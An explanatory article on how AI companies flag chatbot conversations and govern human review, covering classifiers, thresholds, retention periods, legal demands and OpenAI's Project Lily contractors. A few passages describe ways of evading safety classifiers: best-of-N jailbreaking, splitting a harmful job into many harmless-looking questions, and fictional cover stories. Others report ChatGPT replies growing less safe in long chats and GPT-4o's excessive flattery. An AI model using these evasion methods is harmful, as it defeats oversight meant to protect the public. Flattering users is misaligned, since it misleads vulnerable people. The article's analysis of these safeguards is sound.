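# How AI companies govern human review of flagged conversations

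## When can a person read what you type to an AI?

Companies that run AI chatbots can read what people type to them. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all reserve the right to show some conversations to employees or outside contractors. Software handles the great majority of conversations alone, because there are too many for people to read more than a small fraction. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Companies close accounts over what human reviewers read, and sometimes pass it to the police or describe it in public.

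Most of those consequences begin with a flagged conversation, one that software, a user or an outsider has marked as a possible breach of the company's rules or a sign of danger. Programs called classifiers do much of this marking by scoring how likely text is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. In a safety review, a person reads the conversation to decide whether someone broke the rules or is at risk. Trust and safety, the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules on what users may do, handles this review. The company makes a referral if it then reports the user to police or another authority without being asked.

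In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* says the company may share such data with authorities if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that a user has violated its terms or the law. If a company reads many conversations and reports users on thin evidence, it will send police after people who posed no real danger, which is called over-referral.

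Others fear that a company will negligently do nothing when it has signs of a coming attack or suicide on its servers. Under-enforcement is the failure to detect, review or act on a conversation that called for action. The usual example is the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter months earlier without telling the police.

### From the screen to the server

When a user asks ChatGPT about a rash, the app encrypts the message so that an eavesdropper on the same network sees only scrambled data. A server then decrypts it, because the model computes its reply from the readable text. The company stores the question and the answer, normally encrypting them again on disk. Anthropic describes both layers of encryption for Claude, and OpenAI does so for its business products. These layers protect the conversation from thieves and eavesdroppers but not from the company,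 which ordinarily holds the keys.

With a chatbot, the company's server is one of the two ends of the conversation. In an end-to-end encrypted messenger such as Signal, by contrast, the keys exist only on the devices of the people talking, so the company's servers pass along text they cannot decrypt.

Rules and software permissions, known as insider access controls, keep an AI company's employees out of users' chats. Anthropic states that its employees cannot open conversations by default. OpenAI limits access to authorised people with a need to know, and logs every access.

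A person can read a chat later only if the company still has a copy, so storage periods matter as much as permissions. OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then has up to 30 days to remove it, or longer for security or legal reasons. A "temporary" chat never appears in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, or for 72 hours if the user has switched off the Keep Activity setting. Once a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

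A person might read a stored chat for any of four reasons: safety review, quality review, a demand from a government or court, and internal research or debugging.

### Safety review

Software usually starts a safety review, though a report from another user can too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag worrying activity and trained staff who then read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The staff may dismiss the case, refer it for closer review or ban the account. If they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. At Anthropic, only designated members of the trust and safety team may open a conversation for a safety review.

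Users learn about human review mainly from general statements in policies and help pages. Companies notify users individually, if at all, when they penalize them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" notify a user of an enforcement action and the reasons for it, and offers an appeal. It does not offer notice to a user whose conversation a reviewer opened and then cleared, so that user would ordinarily never find out about the review.

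### Quality review

In quality review, the company samples conversations, whether or not they were flagged, and people read and rate them to improve the model. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones for the model to learn from. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors for similar work.

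Companies try to unlink these chats from the people who wrote them. Google disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, and Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID. Neither step removes a name, an employer or an illness that the user typed into the chat, which is why Google warns users not to enter anything confidential they would not want a reviewer to see. OpenAI gives a similar warning.

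Many users may not have taken in such warnings. A person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. The current help page discloses the practice several headings down.

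### Demands from governments and courts

Police, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits can obtain chats through a formal legal demand, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant. How strong a demand they need depends on the information they want. Under OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2025), US authorities can use a subpoena to get non-content data, which is information about the account, such as the name, payment details and login times. They need a warrant or its equivalent to get content, which is what the user and the chatbot said.

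In an emergency, a company can give data to a government without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone may die or be seriously hurt. This is called emergency disclosure. OpenAI describes making these disclosures in response to formal emergency requests from law enforcement, whereas in a referral the company contacts the police first.

OpenAI receives few government requests for user data relative to its number of users. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A single request may cover more than one account. OpenAI reports US national security demands separately, because the government allows companies to publish those only in broad ranges.

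Private litigants can also serve subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before it releases their data in a civil case, "where legally possible and appropriate". A court can also forbid deletion. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted themselves. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June, about three weeks later. The order preserved copies that someone could later read, though it did not itself give anyone access to them.

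A legal demand may also start with a prompt and seek the account behind it. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, discussed these "reverse prompt warrants" and asked whether prosecutors would look for a judge willing to sign one that is not limited to a single user. It also asked how far back OpenAI could search its stored chats for a particular phrase.

### Research and debugging

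An employee may also open a chat to find out why the product failed, or because the user asked for help. OpenAI lists both reasons, but it describes the first only as troubleshooting "issues affecting the product experience" and doesn't state how serious a fault must be before someone opens a conversation. Google says it processes Gemini chats for purposes that include bug fixing and research. Users who write to customer support can guess that someone will look at their chat, but those whose chat happens to illustrate a bug have only the policy's general wording to go on.

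In the help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic tells users that it may use conversations its classifiers flag as possible violations to advance its safety research as well as to enforce its rules.

### What opting out of training changes

All three companies let consumers withhold their chats from model training. This setting mostly controls quality review, and it does not stop safety review at any of the three. Many users probably mistake it for a general privacy setting.

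OpenAI's wording shows that its opt-out setting is narrow. The company gives four reasons why staff and contractors may read content: investigating abuse or a security incident, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving its models. It adds "unless you have opted out" only to the last. Google is more direct, telling users who have switched Keep Activity off that it still uses their chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect "Google, our users, and the public".

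Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training, according to the privacy policy text reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. The clause, which begins "Even if you opt-out", covers purposes such as getting better at detecting harmful content. A flag can also lead to a person reading the chat.

Giving feedback can also undo a user's choice to opt out. If a user who has opted out at OpenAI clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the company may use the entire conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. At Google, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them, and specially trained teams review this material.

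### Consumer, business and developer accounts

Everything so far applies mainly to personal accounts. Companies buy access on different terms, either as a workplace version of the chatbot or through an API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI sets out its terms for developers in a technical guide. The comparison below covers the main arrangements but omits longer storage for legal or safety reasons.

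| OpenAI account | Trains on chats by default? | How long OpenAI keeps chats | Who else can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | People the user shares them with |
| Business (ChatGPT Enterprise) | No | As long as the customer chooses | The customer's administrators |
| Developer, standard | No | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store more | The developer |
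| Developer, zero data retention | No | No copy after the reply, with exceptions | The developer |

A workplace account protects an employee's conversations from being used for training, but the employer may be able to read them. OpenAI's enterprise page used to say that, within an organisation, only end users could view their conversations. In late May 2026, OpenAI changed the page to say that administrators can view, export and delete them (ConductAtlas, 2026).

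Zero data retention is the strongest of these protections. OpenAI processes the request, returns the answer and keeps neither, so its staff have nothing to read afterwards. Customers need OpenAI's approval for it, and they take on responsibility for how their users behave. The promise covers only OpenAI, so an airline that builds a help bot on such an account can still keep its own log of every chat.

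Zero retention does not rule out all human review. OpenAI scans incoming images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for a person to check, whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

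Software can check each zero-retention request as it passes, but cannot look back over a series of them. Someone planning a cyberattack might therefore avoid detection by splitting the job into fifty harmless-looking questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system to address this, called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search it for patterns and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the text. Even after a flag, OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance in an appeal.

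From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required everything that passed through its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). It argued that some misuse shows up only across many requests, and that some attempts at misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected that they could not lawfully or safely let a supplier hold such data, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

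Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list that runs to November 2026, still gives 30-day retention as the default and zero retention as a temporary option for eligible business customers. Anthropic intends to replace that option with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in cloud space that the customer controls. Customers will also decide who reviews flagged activity, so the person who reads an employee's flagged conversation may work for the employer rather than Anthropic.

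## How does a conversation get flagged and put before a reviewer?

Most safety reviews begin when a classifier scores a conversation above a cut-off the company has chosen. In April 2026, OpenAI described the stages before and after this step, from the first automated scan to a banned user's appeal. The other large chatbot companies publicly describe parts of a similar process, some in only a sentence or two.

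### What the software looks for

OpenAI uses several kinds of tools to find possible violations, including hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. By comparing hashes, a company can check an uploaded image against a database of known child abuse images without anyone looking at either. This works well for material already catalogued but is little use for anything new. Blocklists have the same weakness because they contain only words, links or other items that the company already knows to be a problem.

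A company needs software that interprets language if it wants to catch a plan phrased in unfamiliar wording. A classifier might score such a message at 0.97 for a threat of violence. A reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, can judge a whole conversation against the company's written rules, but it generally costs more to run than a simple classifier. OpenAI's April account lists both but doesn't specify the order in which they run or whether either can send a conversation to a person on its own.

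Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. Several can run at once while the user chats. The software can act on a high score without involving a person. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the software can add instructions to Claude's prompt to change the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering. Microsoft (2026) also runs each Copilot prompt and the conversation history through several classifiers before a model replies.

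Users can infer little from a refusal about whether anyone will read the chat, because the software may block a request without opening a case for review, or answer normally and still open one.

This kind of scanning can cover everything a user types. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse.

Some cases start with people instead. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* invites reports from users and outsiders, and warns that the company may act against those who send clearly unfounded ones. Such reports probably matter less for chatbots than for social media, because normally only the user sees the conversation. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for misuse that the classifiers missed by checking for unusual spikes in an account's activity, comparing their own data with outside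 reports, and watching hacker forums and messaging platforms. They can therefore start by investigating a suspicious account and only later read its conversations.

### From the flag to a decision

The first reviewer at OpenAI looks beyond the flagged message, within limits on what reviewers may open, because the software "may identify signals of potential concern without fully capturing intent or nuance." For example, a classifier might flag "I'm going to destroy him on Friday" when the previous ten messages are about a chess tournament.

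The reviewer has to judge both whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. A user can break the rules without threatening anyone's life, for example by asking for help with a phishing email, and a user who is close to violence may have typed nothing the rules forbid.

If the reviewer finds neither concern justified, they can dismiss the case or "deprioritize" it. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a case moved down a queue is still unresolved, and the April account does not specify whether anyone returns to it.

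OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately if a violation is serious enough. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Milder penalties include a warning, limits on the account and a block on sharing particular content. When choosing a penalty, the company considers the severity of the violation, the user's record and what the law requires.

OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases in more detail when they show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria, a fixed list of factors they apply to each case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI's account does not include the list, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight investigators give to, for example, a named target or a history of similar chats. OpenAI also decides at this late stage whether to call the police.

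OpenAI has a separate process for teenagers whose accounts are linked to their parents' accounts. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents. It gives them only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and does not give them access to the conversation.

A user who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can appeal by email or through customer support. OpenAI says in the April account that it reviews appeals, but on its moderation page it says only that it "may reassess". If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. Anthropic also has an appeals process, judging by the list of help pages in its *Safeguards*.

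Appeals show a company only some of its mistakes. People whose accounts it wrongly closed have good reason to appeal, but nobody appeals because a reviewer dismissed their real plan to cause harm. The company may learn of that kind of mistake only from the news.

### Setting the threshold

Dangerous conversations are expensive to find because they are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 100 million chatbot conversations reveal a real plan to hurt someone, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations along with the 90 real plans.

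An error rate of 0.1% across almost 100 million harmless conversations produces about 100,000 wrong flags. Adding the 90 correct flags gives reviewers about 100,090 conversations to read, or roughly 1,100 for every real plan. At five minutes each, the reading would take about 8,340 hours. If the 100 million conversations were a single day's traffic, which is plausible for a service with over a billion weekly users, the company would need more than 1,000 people reading for eight hours a day.

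Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the thing a test looks for is very rare, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms.

The company could raise the score at which the detector flags a conversation. Suppose the stricter setting catches 60% of the plans and wrongly flags only 0.001% of the rest. Reviewers would then have about 1,060 conversations to read, which would take 88 hours, or a day's work for eleven people. About one in 18 of those conversations would contain a real plan. But the detector would miss 40 plans instead of 10.

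| Setting (invented figures) | Conversations for people to read | Real plans among them | Real plans missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | about 100,090 | 90 | 10 | about 8,340 hours |
| Strict threshold | about 1,060 | 60 | 40 | about 88 hours |
| Loose threshold, then a second AI check | about 5,080 | 81 | 19 | about 423 hours |

The loose setting puts 30 more plans in front of a reviewer than the strict one does, and each additional plan takes about 275 hours of reading to find. That time may seem well spent if it prevents a murder. Strangers also read about 99,000 more conversations in which nobody was in danger, many of them presumably about anger, violence or despair.

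A company has to choose its threshold and its staffing level together. Suppose it picks the loose setting but has only 1,000 hours of reviewers' time. Reviewers would get through about 12% of the queue and, if they took cases in random order, find about 11 of the 90 plans. Under the strict setting, they would have found 60 plans in 88 hours. They could do better under the loose setting by reading the highest scores first, but that is the same as raising the threshold. A flag can protect people only if someone reads it in time, and OpenAI has reportedly had a backlog.

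A second automated check can greatly reduce the number of conversations people have to review, though it misses some real plans. In the last row of the table, a reasoning model rereads all 100,090 flagged conversations. It correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones and wrongly clears 10% of the real plans, which leaves people with about 5,080 conversations, including 81 real plans. Microsoft does something like this for businesses that run AI models on Azure, its cloud service. When software detects signs of repeated abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies. By default, AI models review the sample first, and human reviewers follow "as necessary". The second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as being fooled by the same cover story.

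The companies acknowledge parts of this trade-off. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early account of its enforcement, describes using rules and thresholds, which the company kept refining, to trigger automated actions and reviews. Anthropic also queued human reviews to audit the software and decide borderline cases. By 2025, it was describing classifiers that had to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while limiting both computing costs and "enforcement on benign content".

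A company can learn how many flags were wrong by auditing them, but learning how many plans the detector missed is much harder. In the example, the loose setting leaves 10 plans among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations. If staff read a random million of those, they would most likely find none. A company can instead test its detector on conversations written for the purpose, but the result depends on how closely those resemble what dangerous people type.

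### Fiction, jokes and danger spread over many chats

A novelist and someone planning a poisoning can send the same request, word for word, asking how a fictional poisoner could avoid suspicion. If a company's classifier treats fiction as harmless, anyone can easily get around the rules by claiming to be writing a novel, but if it ignores the fictional setting, it will send reviewers many conversations from crime writers.

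Jokes cause similar trouble because they often depend on what the other person already knows. "I'll murder my flatmate if he leaves the dishes again" is an ordinary complaint from most people. A reviewer can look for signs that the threat is serious, such as earlier messages about the flatmate's movements, but knows nothing about the user's life beyond what the user typed. The worked example overstated the reviewers' ability by assuming that they judge every case correctly in five minutes.

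Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Microsoft gives the example of a system that treats prompts containing the word "gay" as potentially harmful, and so blocks legitimate material about gay people. It also says that Copilot's performance may vary by language and is best in English. Both warnings concern Copilot's answers. If the software that selects chats for human review has the same faults, reviewers will read more harmless conversations from gay users and people writing in languages other than English, and some real threats in those languages will go unnoticed.

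Warning signs can also be spread over weeks. A user might ask about a school's timetable in March, door locks in April and ammunition in May. A classifier that scores each question alone would not connect them. A related problem, which OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, was that ChatGPT's own replies could become less safe as a conversation went on, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

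OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for the task. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, a note about what a user wrote last month can lead ChatGPT to treat that user's question about ammunition more carefully. OpenAI presents the notes as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies and does not mention using them to send cases to human reviewers.

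OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had designed to be difficult. Within a single long conversation, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many unsafe replies remain. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

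These figures measure how well ChatGPT responds, so they can't be read as error rates for flagging. Neither OpenAI's April 2026 account nor Anthropic's 2025 account gives the share of flags that are wrong or an estimate of how many dangerous conversations go unflagged. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether either company is closer to the loose or the strict setting in the example.

Anthropic uses a technique called hierarchical summarisation to find misuse that isn't visible in any single exchange. A model summarises each interaction, and then software analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic applies this to possible cyberattacks and to sessions in which Claude operates a computer. It can also expose an automated propaganda campaign in which each post looks unremarkable on its own.

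Another such pattern is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing prompts to its most capable models. Three hundred variations in an afternoon are much harder to explain innocently than a single odd wording. OpenAI likewise said in a 2025 threat report that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo.

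To look for patterns, a company has to keep more text for longer and let software go through more of each person's history. Model-written summaries of conversations can also mislead, because the model may leave out the remark that showed the user was joking.

### Clio and the study of use in aggregate

Anthropic also studies how people in general use Claude, which does not require finding any particular person. Its tool for this is Clio. A language model summarises each conversation in a large sample, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a title and a short description for each group. Staff see these descriptions and the size of each group instead of the chats. Clio leaves out groups with too few users, and Anthropic instructs the models to omit personal details.

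Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to measure how people use Claude and to inform its safeguards. It cites research on Claude's emotional effects on users as an example. The method suits misuse that many people attempt. If thousands of users start asking for fake product reviews, a group for those requests will appear, and staff can build a classifier for them without opening any conversations.

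Clio offers little help with the 100 plans in the worked example. A lone person planning an attack does not form a group, and Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, so that person would not appear in the results. The size of a group also does not show how many of its members mean harm. A group called "questions about explosives" might include one person planning a bombing along with chemistry students and screenwriters.

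Staff also have to trust the descriptions to some extent. If the model handles a dialect badly, its description of conversations in that dialect may be wrong, and staff may have to read some of the originals to find out. Clio spares users from having a person read their conversations, but software still processes them.

### What the companies publish about triggers and storage

All the companies in the table below allow themselves to use conversations from personal accounts for safety purposes. They differ in how precisely they describe what triggers this use and in how long they keep the result. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in its *Terms of Service*.

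| Company | What it says can lead to safety review or safety use | What it says about keeping the chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and user reports | Gives no period for flagged chats in its April 2026 account |
| Anthropic | Classifiers for specific violations, hash matching and account patterns | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, up to 7 for their scores |
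| Google | Suspicious activity and "interactions flagged as problematic" | Up to 3 years once a person has reviewed the chat |
| Microsoft | Suspected violations of its Code of Conduct | 18 months by default for Copilot chats in general |
| Meta | "Safety, integrity, and security" | No period in that wording |
| SpaceXSI | Potential misuse, in its wording for business customers | Deleted chats go within 30 days unless needed for safety, legal or compliance purposes |

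According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven years. Anthropic applies the same periods to its ordinary business products.

The flag alone triggers the longer storage period, whether or not a person confirms it. Anthropic does not say that it stores a chat for less time if a reviewer clears it. At the loose setting in the worked example, a company with this rule could keep about 100,000 harmless conversations for two years. A score may also be kept for five years after its conversation is deleted. Someone could then see that software had judged a user to be violating the rules, but have no text to check whether the software was right.

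Google's three-year retention period applies to conversations that people have reviewed, so a flag alone does not start it. Under its privacy notice, Google can also keep some data longer for legitimate needs such as preventing fraud and abuse. Human reviewers can still see temporary Gemini chats for safety reasons, although Google does not use those chats for training.

*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a change to Instagram's privacy policy that brought conversations with Meta's AI under it. Meta may use these conversations for several purposes, including personalising ads and promoting safety, integrity and security. This wording permits safety review but doesn't explain what would trigger it.

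The Grok entry on deletion comes from xAI's May 2026 policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The quoted clause sets no time limit on the safety exception, so a user who deletes a flagged chat cannot tell when the chat will disappear.

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined AI developers' privacy policies and criticised long storage periods and a general lack of transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*.

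### Who can avoid human review

Microsoft tells personal users of Copilot that they cannot opt out of human review, because its investigators need to review conversations when they suspect a violation. Outside research organisations can also help Microsoft review Copilot conversation logs, for instance to study how people search for extremist content.

Business customers get more control over human review. Google promises organisations that use Gemini through Workspace that no person will review their content without permission. Microsoft lets approved Azure customers switch off both the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring and the human review that relies on it. Software may still check each prompt and reply in real time. If it detects signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review to make later restrictions less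 likely.

SpaceXSI deletes business prompts and replies within 30 days by default, but may keep those flagged as potential violations for longer. Developers can get zero data retention. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* says that a limited number of authorised staff may review business data when the law requires it, and gives investigating potential misuse as an example. SpaceXSI's *Security* says that developers can attach a code representing the user to each request, so the company can trace a violation to one user of an app without needing that user's name.

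Customers do not get comparable privacy when a business uses Meta's AI to answer them. Meta says that the customer, the business and Meta can all see the chat, and that Meta may use outside service providers to support the service.

When a customer is exempt from data retention, a company may have a flag but no conversation for a reviewer to read. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, but stores their text only where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing would put OpenAI in a similar position. OpenAI had not released the technical details when it previewed the system in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders therefore could not check whether the system would find patterns across conversations without anyone at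 OpenAI reading them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system in which software searches a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. Someone still has to sort real misuse from false alarms. Anthropic agrees that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value", but the system lets the customer supply that person.

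A bank's own security team may know at once that an employee asking about malware is paid to test the bank's defences. But if the employee turns out to be a criminal, the bank may have reasons not to disclose it.

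## Who is allowed to read conversations at AI companies?

Four groups may read users' conversations at a large AI company: safety reviewers, investigators of organised misuse such as scams and hacking, engineers and researchers, and outside contractors who rate the chatbot's replies. The public knows most about the contractors, because in September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents about their work for OpenAI.

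OpenAI publishes one set of conditions for everybody. It limits access to people who need to know, logs that access, and requires "authorized personnel" to complete security and privacy training first. It is unclear whether the training rule covers contractors, because the same passage lists OpenAI's own personnel separately from its "trusted service providers" and mentions only confidentiality and security obligations for the providers.

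### Safety reviewers and investigators

OpenAI trains its safety reviewers on its policies and procedures. They work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, with limited access to information about the user. OpenAI doesn't specify whether that information includes the user's name. A reviewer can judge whether a message threatens someone without knowing who wrote it, but an investigator who may have to call the police needs to know the user's identity. A company could hide that identity until a case reaches an investigator, though OpenAI does not mention doing so.

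It also does not specify who employs these reviewers. Some may work for other companies, since OpenAI may send portions of users' content to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes". The mental health and behavioural experts who help with difficult cases might read the conversation itself or only a colleague's summary.

Investigators probably read more of each person's chats than the first reviewer does. To show that an account belongs to a fraud ring, for example, they may have to compare weeks of its conversations with those of other accounts. OpenAI allows access for "investigating abuse or a security incident" but does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. Anthropic's rule for safety reviews is narrower because it specifies which team's designated members may open a conversation.

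### Engineers and researchers

OpenAI lists user support and troubleshooting among its permitted reasons for opening a chat, but does not list research as a separate reason. A researcher would presumably have to justify reading a chat as either investigating abuse or improving the model. A user's opt-out from training covers only model improvement, so it would not apply to a chat read to investigate abuse.

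Engineers can often reproduce a fault with an invented prompt, without opening anyone's chat. OpenAI lists the permitted reasons for access but does not mention asking staff to record which one applies before they open a chat. Its logs may therefore show who read a conversation and when, but not the reason for access.

### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, Cox reported that hundreds of contractors on an OpenAI project called Project Lily were reading real ChatGPT conversations, including whole exchanges. He had seen internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The material included instruction manuals and Slack channels, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

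*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes a contractor's task, which begins with reading what the user typed and briefly summarizing what the person seems to want. The contractor then assesses four ChatGPT replies to that prompt, marking at least three passages in each and explaining why they work or fail, and scores each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better).

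Contractors judge style more than facts. According to Tech Times UK, they look for condescension, flattery, too many emojis and stock chatbot phrasing, and flag only obvious factual errors. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", because OpenAI does not want it to pretend to have a human life. OpenAI has a strong reason to care about flattery, because lawsuits that Cox mentions partly blame several suicides on the excessive agreeableness of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

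Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 contractors each read three conversations an hour, eight hours a day. They would read 7,200 conversations a day, or 1.8 million in a working year of 250 days. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. If every conversation came from a different user, about one user in 500 would have a chat read each year. Any one user's chats would probably go unread that year, but strangers would still have read chats from 1.8 million people.

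Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK. A contractor could still come across a threat that the classifiers missed. OpenAI does not explain what the contractor should do in that case, either on its help page or in its April 2026 account of safety review.

### What contractors can learn about a user

OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors, but they sometimes see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. According to Constantin, this summary can reveal earlier uses of the chatbot and hint at the user's location. Contractors may need it to judge whether ChatGPT has used its memories sensibly. But a contractor who learns that a user breeds greyhounds in a particular small town and has just received a rare diagnosis may be able to identify them without a name.

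Before a chat reaches the contractors, OpenAI runs it through software called Privacy Filter, which masks personal details. OpenAI has released a version for other developers and uses an adapted one itself. The software labels eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It can then replace each detail with a general label, so the name in "Hi Jordan" becomes a label for a private person. It has no category for employers, occupations or illnesses.

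On a standard set of test texts, the released version of the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it marked as personal was correct. The more personal details a conversation contains, the more likely the filter is to miss at least one. If it misses each detail independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one of ten remains is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The rate for real chats could be higher or lower, partly because OpenAI's internal version differs from the one it tested in public. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, may perform differently across languages, and can remove too little from short texts. It also says the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and that human review remains important for legal, medical and financial material. That advice is of little use here, because the filter is supposed to keep personal details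 from human reviewers.

### Had OpenAI told its users?

The help page that OpenAI pointed to after the story partly supports the company. In June 2026, the page already said, under the heading "Authorized human access to content", that staff and service providers might access chats to improve OpenAI's models. Miranda is therefore wrong that OpenAI had never explicitly disclosed human readers.

Users could easily have looked instead at OpenAI's page about how it uses people's data to improve its models, which is a more obvious place to check. When OpenAI updated that page in March 2026, it described steps to reduce personal information in training data but did not mention that people might read the chats. The page still did not mention this in August, a month before the story.

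Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked anything and no access control failed. Human rating of replies is a standard part of training large language models, and he considers only the programme's size and its use of real chats to be new. This is a good answer to the claim that Project Lily was a security breach, but it does not address users' objection that they never knowingly agreed to it.

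In mid-September, two ChatGPT users filed a similar complaint as a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI could cite its help page in its defence, and the court may then have to decide whether users can consent to this through a page most of them have never opened.

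In Europe, a company that collects personal data must tell people who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. Constantin thinks OpenAI couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that a chat without a username is no longer personal data by the time a contractor sees it, because of a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The case concerned an EU agency that had passed people's comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that the duty to inform people applies before any transfer and depends on the collector's point of view, not the recipient's. Since OpenAI knows which account a chat came from, it would have to inform the user even if no contractor could work out who wrote it.

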